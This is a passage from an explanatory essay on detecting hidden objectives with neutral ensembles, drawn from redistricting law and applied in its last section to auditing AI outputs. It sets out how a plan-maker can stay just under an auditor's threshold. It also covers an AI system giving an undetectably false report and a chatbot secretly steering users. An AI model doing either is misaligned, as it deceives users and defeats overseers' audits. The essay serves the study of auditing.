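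Finding a plan that just passes is not difficult. A maker can build the same ensemble as the auditor and search with hill climbing or short bursts. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, short bursts needed about 11,000 steps to push the efficiency gap to 25% in the Democrats' favour, and a maker who wants to pass need not go that far. Under Utah's 95% rule, mapmakers would have known the cutoff in advance. Keeping the exact score secret makes such tuning harder, but it leaves honest makers unsure what standard they must meet.

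The 1.96 limit applies only to the score the auditor tests. The maker can gain much more on an objective that this score measures badly, as the mean–median results show.

### Adding up many decisions

A state usually draws its congressional map once a decade, but other makers produce plans far more often, such as weekly work schedules. A small bias that is invisible in each plan can become obvious in the total. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a plan's score exceeds the average of its own ensemble. For n plans, the combined score is

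combined z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / √n

If n plans are neutral and independent, the sum of their z-scores has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √n. Dividing this sum by √n gives a combined z with a standard deviation of 1. If a hidden objective shifts every plan by d standard deviations, the sum rises by nd on average, so the combined z rises by d√n.

A test that flags the top 1% would catch a shift of 0.5 in a single plan about 3% of the time. Over 100 plans, the same shift gives an average combined z of 0.5 × √100 = 5, which neutral plans would reach about once in 3.5 million audits. To catch a shift 95% of the time with a false alarm rate of 1%, the shift multiplied by the square root of the number of plans has to be about 3.97. This takes 64 plans for a shift of 0.5 and 395 for a shift of 0.2.

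A maker who knows that the auditor will combine the results from n plans has to shift each plan less. To keep the combined z from exceeding 1.96, the shift per plan can be at most 1.96/√n standard deviations.

| Number of plans | Largest hidden shift per plan | Total hidden gain | Total if the auditor tests each plan separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 3.92 | 7.84 |
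| 25 | 0.39 | 9.8 | 49 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 19.6 | 196 |

The figures are in standard deviations. Combining the evidence reduces the hidden gain over 100 plans by 90%, but the total still grows with the number of plans, so a patient maker can build up a substantial advantage without failing a test.

This calculation assumes that the plans' z values are independent when the makers are neutral, so knowing one plan's z does not help to predict another's. A schedule copied from last week's with a few changes violates this assumption. If the z values of 100 plans have a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the combined z has a standard deviation of √(1 + 99 × 0.1), or 3.3, instead of 1. A combined z of 5 is then unremarkable, because it is about 1.5 standard deviations above zero.

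A systematic error in the baseline is worse, because combining more plans makes the error look more statistically significant. If the auditor's ensembles are all off by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction, the error hardly matters for one plan, but an honest maker's combined z would average 1 after 100 plans and 10 after 10,000. Changing a sampler's settings or a soft constraint can easily shift a baseline by 0.1 standard deviations, so an auditor who combines thousands of plans needs a far more accurate baseline than one who tests a single plan. The auditor also has to include every plan from a period fixed in advance, since picking only the suspicious ones would produce a high combined z even if all the plans were neutral.

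### Fifty states together

The closest real case of adding up results across plans is a study of the congressional maps drawn after the 2020 census. *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2022) compared each state's map with 5,000 maps generated by sequential Monte Carlo under that state's rules. Six states had only one district, and so only one possible map, which left 44 to test.

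Their score was the expected number of seats, calculated from past presidential votes and a model of how much elections vary. For example, a Georgia district that was 56.1% Republican counted as 0.83 of a Republican seat because, under the model, Republicans had an 83% chance of winning it. Counting fractions of seats avoids the ties that make whole seats a coarse score.

The enacted map fell outside the central 95% of its ensemble in 20 of the 44 states, compared with about two expected by chance. The deviations gave Republicans a total of 8.6 seats in some states and Democrats a total of 6.2 in others, for a net Republican gain of about 2.3 seats. The largest deviation was in Texas, where Republicans gained about two seats. Republicans gained slightly less than two in Florida, as did Democrats in Illinois.

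The formula for combined evidence assumes that the hidden objective pushes every score the same way. That was not true here, because Republicans controlled the process in some states and Democrats in others. An auditor who looked only at the national total, which shows whether the whole House map favours one party, would have missed most of the gerrymandering. To test whether mapmakers favour their own side, the auditor would have to count each deviation as positive when it helps the party that drew the map.

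Four of the 20 outlying maps, in Pennsylvania, North Carolina, Michigan and Iowa, came from courts or commissions rather than partisan mapmakers, and Kenny and colleagues do not classify them as gerrymanders. Michigan's map may be an outlier because of a missing constraint. The state's rules require partisan fairness, but the simulations did not impose it directly because it was unclear which measure to use.

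The national total also depends on the assumed national vote, which Jasny, Simko and colleagues (2025) varied in *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*. If Democrats win 51.5%, their average share in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, they lose an estimated 2.39 seats to gerrymandering, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 4.69. If the vote is tied, the estimated loss falls to 0.12 seats, with an interval from a loss of 2.43 to a gain of 2.16, and the number of states outside the 95% range falls from 20 to 15. A 1.5-point change in the assumed vote can therefore determine whether the national bias is statistically significant.

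The total effect on competition between the parties was clearer, because Republican and Democratic maps both tended to reduce it, so their effects added up instead of cancelling. Kenny and colleagues counted the districts where each party's expected vote was between 47.5% and 52.5%. The enacted maps had 34, compared with an average of 50 in the ensembles. Jasny and colleagues found a similar loss of competitive districts under both assumptions about the national vote.

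## When does an outlier show intent?

An outlier may be evidence for three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

- The plan is unlikely under the neutral distribution.
- The maker optimized the score, meaning that the process of drawing and choosing the plan favoured high-scoring plans.
- The maker meant to do so, and the score was not just a by-product of some other aim.

The rank p-value is direct evidence only of how unlikely the plan is. A maker can optimize a score without meaning to. Suppose a mostly Republican legislature tells its mapmaker to give every sitting member a safe district. The mapmaker will reject maps that endanger those members, most of which would have more Democratic seats, although nobody asked for a partisan advantage. A maker can also intend an advantage and fail to get one. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Rucho v.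 Common Cause* (2019) describes the "dummymanders" of earlier decades, partisan maps that were based on little more than guesses and sometimes went spectacularly wrong.

### How likely is it that a flagged plan was rigged?

Call a plan rigged if a hidden objective shaped it, and honest otherwise. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged plan was rigged:

P(rigged, given a flag) = (power × share rigged) / (power × share rigged + false alarm rate × share honest)

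Suppose that 10% of plans are rigged, and that the test has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 are rigged, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 honest plans. The probability that a flagged plan is rigged is therefore 80/125, or 64%. Someone who took the 5% false alarm rate to mean that a flagged plan has a 95% chance of being rigged would be far too confident.

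The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the test, the odds that a plan is rigged are 1 to 9. A flag is 80/5 = 16 times as likely for a rigged plan as for an honest one, so a flag raises the odds to 16 to 9. The table shows how the result depends on the share of rigged plans and the false alarm rate, with power fixed at 80%.

| Share of plans rigged | False alarm rate 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
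|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |

Fixing the power makes the right-hand columns too favourable, because a stricter cutoff usually catches fewer rigged plans.

One ensemble can't reveal how common rigged plans are, but a large set of audited plans can give a rough idea. If the power and the false alarm rate are known, then

share rigged = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (power − false alarm rate)

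Kenny and colleagues found that 20 of 44 congressional maps fell outside the central 95% of their ensembles. If the test has a power of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, about 54% of the maps were rigged, and a flagged map had a 95% chance of being rigged. Nobody has measured the test's power, so these figures are only illustrative, but an auditor who suspects a congressional map in a state under one party's control can reasonably start with much higher odds than 1 to 9.

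The false alarm rate is hard to estimate. With a 5% cutoff, the test flags about 5% of plans drawn by the sampler, but Bayes' rule requires the rate for plans drawn by honest people, who have habits and goals that the sampler lacks. If 15% of honest plans fall beyond the cutoff, the test flags 135 of the 900 honest plans in the example, and the probability that a flagged plan was rigged drops from 64% to 37%. The retired judges' map in North Carolina was reassuring on this point, but some of the outliers in the national study came from courts or commissions.

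### Choosing the score afterwards

An analyst who tries many scores can make the false alarm rate much worse. If an honest plan has a 5% chance of failing on each of 20 independent scores, the chance that it fails at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

An analyst who flags every plan that fails any of the 20 tests will flag about 577 of the 900 honest plans in the earlier example. Even if the analyst also catches all 100 rigged plans, a flagged plan has less than a 15% chance of being rigged, compared with 10% before testing.

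The simplest way to correct for testing many scores is to divide the cutoff by the number of scores. With 20 scores, a 5% cutoff becomes 0.25% on each, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the scores are independent. This is stricter than necessary when the scores overlap, as most measures of partisan advantage do. Alternatively, the analyst can find the actual plan's most extreme rank on any of the 20 scores and compare it with the most extreme rank of each plan in the ensemble. If most neutral plans are also extreme on at least one score, the actual plan's most extreme rank will not stand out.

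Either correction works only if the analyst counts everything that was tried, including alternative elections, constraints and samplers. In a lawsuit, one side can also commission analyses from several experts and present only the one that helps. Tam observes that experts who testify repeatedly about redistricting almost always appear for the same political party, whether it is accusing or defending. This is a good reason for a court to ask which other analyses each side ran, though it doesn't make any particular analysis wrong.

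### Innocent explanations

Ruling out chance still leaves the possibility that the maker had a legitimate reason that the sampler did not include.

One such reason is a goal that the maker held but did not state. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) concerned a congressional map with a very odd district, which stretched some 250 miles from Shreveport in northwest Louisiana to Baton Rouge in the southeast. The state had drawn a second majority-Black district because a federal judge had found that its previous map, with only one, probably violated the Voting Rights Act. Voters who challenged the previous map had proposed a more conventional route, from Baton Rouge to the northeast. That route would have put Julia Letlow, a Republican incumbent, in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans, and the legislature wanted to protect her. An analyst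 who knew only that Louisiana needed two majority-Black districts might have found the route it chose suspicious, but adding the goal of protecting Letlow to the constraints would make that route much less surprising.

An innocent explanation for an outlier is easy to invent afterwards, so it needs its own test. A real goal usually affects more than the suspicious score. A mapmaker who claims to have kept river valleys together should also have done so where it lost the favoured party votes. The claimed goal is probably an excuse if it explains only the boundaries that helped that party.

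A permitted goal may also correlate with the suspected one. In the American South, the usual example is race and party. The federal judge in the Louisiana case found that as few as 12% of white voters supported Black voters' preferred candidates in statewide contests. A map that weakens Democrats there will tend to weaken Black voters too, and vice versa. If an auditor thinks a map is equally likely to have had a partisan aim or a racial one, and either would produce a certain outlier 80% of the time, then finding that outlier leaves the two aims equally likely.

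| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of such an outlier | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aim | 80% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Partisan aim | 10% | 80% | 47.6% |
| Racial aim | 10% | 80% | 47.6% |

The outlier nearly rules out chance, but it doesn't show whether the mapmaker's aim was racial or partisan. A larger ensemble or a smaller p-value wouldn't help, since both aims predict the same result. The auditor needs a score on which the two aims differ, such as how the map treats Black Democrats compared with white Democrats.

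Sometimes the aim behind an outlier belongs to someone other than the mapmaker. Tam notes that some American cities drew their boundaries to exclude nonwhite neighbourhoods or to spare wealthier residents from paying for services in poorer areas. A mapmaker who keeps those cities whole today may reproduce some of the effects without sharing the purpose.

### Do the rules force the result?

A maker accused of rigging a plan can validly argue that the rules left no choice only if the analyst omitted a rule or applied it too loosely. If the rules did leave no choice, and the sampler enforced the same rules, every sampled plan would have the same result and the actual plan would not be an outlier.

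A more common defence is that a fairer plan would have meant giving up something else. For example, Columbus, Ohio, has such an irregular outline that a district following it closely can't be compact. Judges and scholars have often inferred from such conflicts that redistricting is full of trade-offs. Stephanopoulos, in *Redistricting Without Tradeoffs* (2026), tested that belief with more than 14 billion computer-generated maps of congressional and state legislative districts in seven states. The maps came from a collaboration with two researchers from the 315-ensemble study. Stephanopoulos compared criteria two at a time, including compactness, respect for county lines, partisan fairness, competitiveness and minority representation.

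The trade-offs were "generally weak to nonexistent". For most pairs of criteria, the correlation was close to zero, so a map that did better on one was no more likely to do worse on the other. Partisan fairness and competitiveness often improved together. The ALARM project's congressional maps, which a different algorithm produced for all 44 states with more than one district, led to the same conclusions.

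Trade-offs eventually become unavoidable, when a map can be improved on one criterion only by making it worse on another. Economists call the set of such maps the Pareto frontier. Stephanopoulos found that real maps were usually far from it. Even at the frontier, a small loss on one criterion typically allowed a large gain on the other.

A further experiment suggests why people believe the criteria conflict. Stephanopoulos started from a map drawn by a court and let an algorithm modify it. At first, improving one criterion tended to harm another. As the algorithm moved further from the original, these conflicts faded, and it eventually found many maps better than the court's. A person who adjusts one map by hand sees only the early part of this process. Such a mapmaker could sincerely but wrongly believe that the rules forced a biased result, so disproving that excuse doesn't prove that the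 mapmaker was lying.

Even when pairs of criteria are only weakly correlated, it may still be hard for a map to score well on all of them. Suppose there are eight unrelated criteria. If a map is exactly average on all of them, about one neutral map in 256 (2^8) will score better on every one. If it is in the top tenth on all eight, only one in 100 million will. Most official maps are probably closer to the first case, given their distance from the frontier, but an unusually good map could be hard to improve.

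The finding also doesn't rule out geography as an innocent explanation. The concentration of Democrats in cities can shift the whole range of neutral maps towards Republicans, even if the more compact of those maps are no more biased than the others. An ensemble already allows for this shift. Trade-offs can also be weak in general without being weak in every state, as Utah's county rule showed.

Stephanopoulos's work is therefore most useful as a guide to the burden of proof. A mapmaker who says that compactness or county lines forced a biased result is making an unusual claim, and should be able to support it by showing that the less biased maps in an ensemble perform worse on that criterion.

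### *Rucho* and the missing baseline

*Rucho* combined challenges to North Carolina's 2016 map, drawn by Republicans, and a Maryland map drawn by Democrats. At oral argument, a lawyer for the challengers called the North Carolina map the most extreme partisan gerrymander the court had seen in decades. According to Tam, Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied that "extreme" implies a baseline, and asked, "Extreme compared to what?" An ensemble of neutral maps provides a baseline for that comparison.

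Two other justices objected to that answer. Neil Gorsuch doubted that anyone could interpret such a baseline without bringing in proportional representation. Tam responds that a sampler with no partisan information can't have proportionality built into it, though its maps may be proportional in some states.

Samuel Alito asked why one map in the baseline should be treated differently from another if all of them were drawn without partisan data. Tam compares this to tossing a coin. A fair coin will land heads 55 or more times in 100 tosses about 18% of the time, so 55 heads is no reason for suspicion. It could also land heads 100 times in a row, but anyone who saw that would bet that the coin was biased. Similarly, if a hundred supposedly nonpartisan decisions all help one party, partisanship is the better explanation.

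The analogy answers Alito's question, but it makes the inference look easier than it is. Unlike coin tosses, the decisions behind a map are not independent, so a single unstated goal, such as protecting incumbents, can push a hundred boundary decisions in the same direction. A biased coin is also the only plausible cause of 100 heads, whereas a redistricting outlier usually has several possible causes.

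The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that federal courts cannot decide partisan gerrymandering claims. The majority accepted that the mapmakers had acted on purpose, saying the cases involved "blatant examples of partisanship driving districting decisions". But it reasoned that some partisan intent is lawful and that the Constitution supplies no standard for how much is too much.

In her dissent, Kagan proposed lining up all the maps that could be drawn under a state's own criteria and measuring how far the actual map was from the median. The majority rejected this for two reasons. The baseline would depend on "criteria offered by the gerrymanderers themselves", so the same map could be constitutional or not depending on what its makers said they were trying to do. And even with an agreed baseline, a court would still have to choose a cutoff. The majority asked whether a map 20%, 40% or 60%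 away from the median would be acceptable.

Relying on the maker's own criteria is a weakness in a national constitutional rule. It matters less when testing whether a maker concealed something, because a hidden objective is by definition a departure from what the maker said. This reasoning fails when the maker openly declares the partisan aim, as North Carolina's legislature did in 2016. Choosing a cutoff is a problem for any legal standard, but it concerns how much advantage the law should tolerate, which is a separate question from whether the maker sought an advantage.

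State courts can still hear partisan gerrymandering claims after *Rucho*. The majority pointed to Florida, whose constitution forbids drawing districts "with the intent to favor or disfavor a political party". Under such a law, an outlier can be evidence of a violation. According to Stephanopoulos, courts that hear these cases commonly ask whether the mapmakers had partisan intent, whether the map has a large and lasting partisan effect, and whether there is a legitimate nonpartisan justification. In 2023, New Mexico's supreme court adopted this test, which Kagan had set out in her *Rucho* dissent. An ensemble is most directly relevant to the effect and the justification.

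### Separating race from politics

Federal courts still hear claims about race, and the inference from outlier to intent has become central to those cases. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids election practices that give members of a racial group less opportunity than others to elect representatives of their choice. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), Alabama proposed using an ensemble as the legal test. Experts would generate millions of maps without racial data and count the districts in each map where minority voters formed a majority. The median or average count would be the "race-neutral benchmark", and a challenge could succeed only if the state's map departed from it.

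Alabama thus wanted to use the method in its defense, to show that its map was ordinary. The court declined to require the benchmark. As the U.S. Supreme Court later described the case in *Callais*, part of the difficulty was practical, because the simulations were expensive and only a small group of university researchers could run them. The legal difficulty was that *Milligan* treated Section 2 as a law about effects, and a map can be typical of race-blind maps and still leave minority voters with less opportunity than others.

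*Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024) concerned racial gerrymandering, which is a claim about intent. According to the passages that the U.S. Supreme Court quotes in *Callais*, challengers must "disentangle race from politics", and they lose if either could explain a district's shape. The Court also observed in *Alexander* that computer algorithms can easily control for partisan preferences. This is a serious problem for an ensemble that leaves out a partisan aim the state openly claims, because it can show that the map is unlikely to be neutral but not whether the reason was race or party, as in the table above.

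*Callais*, decided 6 to 3 on April 29, 2026, extended this reasoning to Section 2. In the majority opinion, Alito describes a legislature's goals as if they were settings in a computer program. The program must produce the right number of districts with nearly equal populations, and the legislature may then add any permissible criteria, such as compactness, protecting incumbents or helping a party. The majority held that Section 2 guarantees minority voters only the chance they have under the resulting map.

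The majority then gives an example that closely resembles an outlier test. In it, the state's criteria yield many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state has no legitimate reason for rejecting all of them in favour of a map with none. The inference of a racial motive is then strong, and a court may find a violation without deciding whether the motive that counts is that of the legislature as an institution, particular members or the hired mapmaker. The court can therefore stop just short of saying that anyone meant to discriminate.

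Challengers who offer alternative maps must now draw them without using race as a criterion, and the maps must achieve all the state's legitimate goals as well as the state's own map does. Those goals can include a target number of seats for a party or a specific margin of victory for certain incumbents.

An ensemble is in some ways well suited to these conditions. The sampler can draw maps without racial data, and the analyst can use that data only afterwards, to count the majority-minority districts in each map. Kagan points out in her dissent that the majority never explains exactly what it means to "use" race, so it isn't certain that courts will accept this approach. The analyst can also give the sampler the state's political goals as constraints. If many of the resulting maps meet every goal and contain a majority-Black district, politics doesn't adequately explain a map that has none.

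Kagan argues that in most places such maps can't exist. Her example is a state with six districts, one of them a round county that is 90% Black and votes heavily Democratic. The other five are 90% white and vote heavily Republican. The legislature cuts the county into six slices and attaches each to a white district. If the state says it wanted six safe Republican seats, every alternative map must have six too. But any map with a majority-Black district has a Democratic seat, so the challengers fail at the first step, whatever the legislature's real motive was. The test therefore has no statistical power in the places where people most often bring these cases.

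The majority accepts that a challenge will fail if nobody can separate race from politics, since a state is entitled to pursue partisan advantage. But it points out that the two can sometimes be separated within a party, as in the 1986 case that established the earlier framework, where most white voters in the area refused to support any Black candidate in Democratic primaries. Kagan replies that a state could defeat even a challenge like that by citing another political goal, such as protecting a particular incumbent.

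The majority and Kagan largely agree about what the evidence can show when race and party coincide, but they disagree about who should lose when it is ambiguous and whether intent should matter at all. Congress amended Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in 1982, after an earlier ruling had required proof of discriminatory purpose. Kagan reads the amended section as making discriminatory results sufficient. The majority reads it as requiring a strong inference of intentional discrimination, because the Act enforces the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only intentional discrimination.

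The majority's argument is weaker where it assumes that challengers can easily find a suitable alternative map if one exists. Samplers sometimes miss whole groups of permitted maps, and maps that meet a goal as specific as a certain incumbent's margin of victory could be so rare among sampled maps that only a dedicated search would find one. A failed search is good evidence that no such map exists only if the search method has succeeded on similar problems. Stephanopoulos did not test trade-offs with a state's political goals, but expects that in many cases challengers will be unable to meet the requirement that their map achieve those goals.

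In *Rucho*, the Court refused to measure a map against criteria its makers supplied, but *Callais* requires challengers to do so. The rulings are legally compatible because *Rucho* concerned how much partisanship the Constitution allows, while the question in *Callais* is whether anything other than permitted goals explains a map. For an auditor, though, this means a maker can weaken the test by declaring more goals.

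### Evidence from outside the ensemble

Tam compares ensembles with DNA analysis, which shows only whether the defendant's genetic material matches a sample from the scene. A match may be powerful evidence, but the court still has to consider intent, the burden of proof and defences such as insanity or self-defence. Similarly, an ensemble shows only how unusual a map is. Whether the map is unlawful depends on a legal theory that mathematics can't provide.

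Tam also stresses that scientists had tested DNA profiling in laboratories before courts relied on it. In a case often cited as its first practical use, profiling helped a Ghanaian boy enter Britain by showing that he was very probably the child of the woman he called his mother. Tam wants redistricting algorithms to be similarly validated outside the courtroom, and suggests that courts appoint their own neutral experts.

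Ensembles require careful use, but they can still deserve considerable weight. An outlier is most informative alongside other evidence, which is also how a DNA match usually appears in court. Records of how a plan was made are especially useful because they can be direct evidence of the maker's purpose. In Utah, for example, the judge relied partly on evidence that the mapmaker had party data on screen.

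The record in *Rucho* was unusually complete. As Kagan recounts it, the Republican leaders of North Carolina's redistricting committee told their mapmaker, Thomas Hofeller, to preserve the party's 10 to 3 advantage in seats. One of them, David Lewis, told legislators that they were not aiming for 11 to 2 only because such a map did not seem possible. In Maryland, the consultant who drew the map was told to produce seven reliable Democratic seats out of eight and to protect every Democratic incumbent. Population changes required the Sixth District, then safely Republican, to lose only about 10,000 people. The new map moved about 360,000 people out and 350,000 in, which removed more than 66,000 registered Republicans and added about 24,000 registered Democrats.

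Records like these also improve the statistical test. With Maryland's instruction, the analyst knows that the right score is the number of Democratic seats and doesn't have to try twenty different scores. Records can also show which legitimate goals the maker was actually pursuing at the time, which helps the analyst decide what constraints belong in the ensemble. The analyst can use the ensemble to check whether the maker succeeded and how much of the advantage would have arisen anyway.

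The flagged plan discussed earlier had odds of 16 to 9 of being rigged, or a probability of 64%. Suppose that investigators find an incriminating instruction in half of all cases where a plan was rigged, and something that looks like one in 5% of cases where it was honest. Finding such a document would multiply the odds by 10 and raise the probability to 95%. This assumes that outliers among honest plans are no more likely than other honest plans to come with a suspicious-looking document, and that the same is true among rigged plans.

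If investigators search and find nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.50/0.95, and the probability falls to 48%. It should fall less if the maker expected an investigation. Kagan's dissent in *Callais* quotes a 1982 Senate report warning that officials could plant "a false trail" of resolutions and other documents disclaiming any racial motive. If careful makers leave an incriminating record in only 5% of cases, as often as honest makers appear to, finding nothing leaves the probability at 64%.

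## What would count as a neutral ensemble for an AI system's output?

A legislature only has to draw a legal map, but someone who gives an AI system a task usually wants a good result. Random plans are therefore a misleading baseline, because a good plan is an outlier among them even when the system has no hidden objective.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a staff rota that covers every shift with as little overtime as possible. Giving extra shifts to part-time staff is one way to avoid overtime, so a good rota gives them more shifts than most random rotas do. If an auditor suspects the system of secretly favouring part-timers and compares its rota with random ones, the rota may well be an outlier even if the suspicion is wrong.

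Choosing a rota for low overtime can also greatly change the part-timers' share. Suppose that overtime savings and the part-timers' share both follow bell curves among random rotas, with a correlation of 0.5. If the system's rota is 4 standard deviations better than average on overtime, its expected part-timers' share is 0.5 × 4 = 2 standard deviations above average. Only 2.3% of random rotas have a share that high, but that share is average among rotas with equally little overtime. The baseline must therefore consist of plans about as good as the one under test.

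The other parts of the redistricting method have fairly direct counterparts in AI auditing. The counterparts in this table are proposed by analogy and are not an established auditing standard.

| Part | Electoral map | Output of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A map of all the districts | A complete rota, allocation, set of orders or written answer |
| Stated constraints | Legal criteria, such as equal population | The user's instructions and the rules the developer or operator openly claims to follow |
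| Quality | Matters little once a map is legal | How well the output achieves the stated goals |
| Sampler | A program with no access to election results | A program, model or group of people with no stake in the suspected objective |
| Target distribution | Often the spanning tree distribution | How likely each acceptable output should be |
| Score | Seats won by a party | For example, the share of orders that go to one supplier |
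| Suspected objective | Party advantage | For example, favouring that supplier |

With an AI system, it is less obvious whose objective is hidden, and from whom. An airline might explicitly instruct its chatbot to steer passengers towards hotels that the airline owns, without telling the passengers. An auditor acting for the passengers should leave that instruction out of the ensemble's constraints, just as the researchers who studied North Carolina's 2016 map left out the legislature's openly partisan criterion.

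The method also suits choices better than factual reports. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) imagine a treatment that would help 40% of patients. A designer gives an AI system an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. In the worst case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does, but the system reports that the need is zero in the smaller group and two-thirds in the larger one. Because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the report matches the known total, so the designer can't detect the lie and treats only the larger group.

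An ensemble of reports that match the known total would not help the designer, because the truth and the lie would both be outliers. The need in the larger group can be anything from zero to two-thirds in these reports, with the truth at one end of the range and the lie at the other. There is no reason to expect a true report to be typical of the reports that the designer's data allow.

### Baselines of equal quality

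Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers (2016) provides a model of a baseline made of good plans. A quantilizer is a design for an AI system that chooses at random among the best options instead of always taking the top one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the procedure:

1. Start with a base distribution over possible actions. For example, it might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.
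2. Rank the actions by how well they are expected to serve the stated goal.
3. Draw one at random from the top fraction q.

Taylor wanted to make powerful systems safer, since an extreme optimizer may reach its goal in a strange and harmful way. A quantilizer discards every action outside the top fraction q of the base distribution, which makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

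An auditor can use the same procedure to build a neutral ensemble, although Taylor did not propose this. The auditor samples plans under the stated constraints, keeps the fraction q that best achieve the stated goals, and ranks the actual plan's score among theirs. The kept plans represent what a maker would produce if it worked hard at the stated task and didn't care about the suspected objective.

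The 1/q limit is useful here too. If a fraction p of all sampled plans score at least as high as the actual plan, then

p-value among the top fraction q ≤ p/q

This limit holds however closely quality and the score are related, because it allows for the worst case, in which every high-scoring plan is also a good one. Suppose one random rota in a million gives part-timers as many shifts as the actual rota does, and one in a hundred has as little overtime. Then at most one in 10,000 of the rotas with that little overtime favours part-timers as much, so quality alone can't explain the result. But if only one rota in 100,000 has so little overtime, the limit is one in ten, and quality might fully explain the result.

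Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had described the same kind of rank calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all possible outcomes, find the share that rank at least as high as the actual one in the order of preference, and express the result in bits:

optimization power = log₂(1 / share)

An outcome in the top 1/1,024 represents 10 bits of optimization. The seat count under North Carolina's 2012 map has a p-value of about 0.0028, or about 8.5 bits of optimization for Republican seats. In bits, the limit p/q becomes a subtraction. The rota with a one-in-a-million score has 19.9 bits on the suspected objective. If its quality accounts for at most 6.6 bits, at least 13.3 bits remain unexplained.

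Yudkowsky also observes that people judge how impressive a solution is by comparing it with what they would find obvious, not with random noise. An auditor does much the same when comparing a plan with competent alternatives.

It is hard to choose q. If q is too large, the plans in the ensemble are worse than the actual plan, and honest skill can look like a hidden objective. If q is too small, few plans remain, and some may be there only because the auditor's measure of quality overrates them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this problem in experiments that picked the best of n outputs by an imperfect score. As n grew, the true quality of the chosen output eventually fell.

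Drawing from a wider group of good options reduces this problem, at least when few of them are overrated. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result for an agent that picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. But the practical benefit may be small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softer selection on AI models that control robots and found only a modest improvement. An auditor should therefore try several values of q and report them all.

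A deeper problem is where to get a trusted base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that quantilizers need one but come with no account of its source. Auditors have to solve the same problem before they can trust an ensemble.

### Where the alternatives could come from

For rotas, allocations and routes, an auditor can write a sampler much like those for maps. It might swap two workers' shifts at each step, reject rotas that break a rule, and add a penalty for overtime to the energy J so that most of the sampled rotas are good. The main advantages are that the auditor knows the target distribution and that the sampler can't share the AI system's hidden objective unless a constraint builds it in, as the exemption for Salt Lake County did in Utah. But the sampler reflects only the rules that someone has written down. If two nurses can't work together and the rules don't mention it,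 a rota made without a hidden objective may look strange beside the samples. Nobody can write a sampler like this for legal advice or an essay.

An auditor can produce alternatives for any task by running the same AI system many times, and they will be about as good as the original output. Comparing the original with these alternatives can expose an objective that comes from something the auditor can remove before the new runs, such as an operator's secret instruction. It can't expose an objective the model acquired in training, because every new output will reflect it too.

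The sampling settings also affect the result. A language model's temperature controls how strongly it favours its most likely outputs. At temperature T, the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. Two options with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1 become 69% and 31% at T = 0.5. Lower temperatures narrow the ensemble, which can make an ordinary output an outlier. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a language-model training method that also needs reference outputs. It kept the temperature at 1 because lower settings reduced the variation in those outputs' quality.

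A controlled comparison can avoid the problem of a shared objective. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues gave models pairs of prompts that differed only in the suspect factor. One task asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A matching prompt swapped the causes. A model that ignores the donation should give an answer that favors the good cause half the time, averaged over both prompts. In another task, the researchers randomly attached the names of four AI models to answers from a single model, so an unbiased judge would choose each name 25% of the time.

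This design works even when every output comes from the suspect model, because a preference pushes the two versions in opposite directions. However, the auditor must be able to change the inputs and know which factor to change. The result also describes the outputs as a set, so it can't show whether any one of them was biased. Betley and colleagues add that finding no bias may only mean that the model has no preference between those particular options.

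Using other companies' models looks like a simple way to get independent alternatives, but the models are far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. For n forecasters whose errors are equally variable and have a correlation of r between every pair, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

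n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three models correlated at r = 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, while three people correlated at r = 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. The models that best match the suspect system's quality may therefore be among the least independent.

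Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging the same claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

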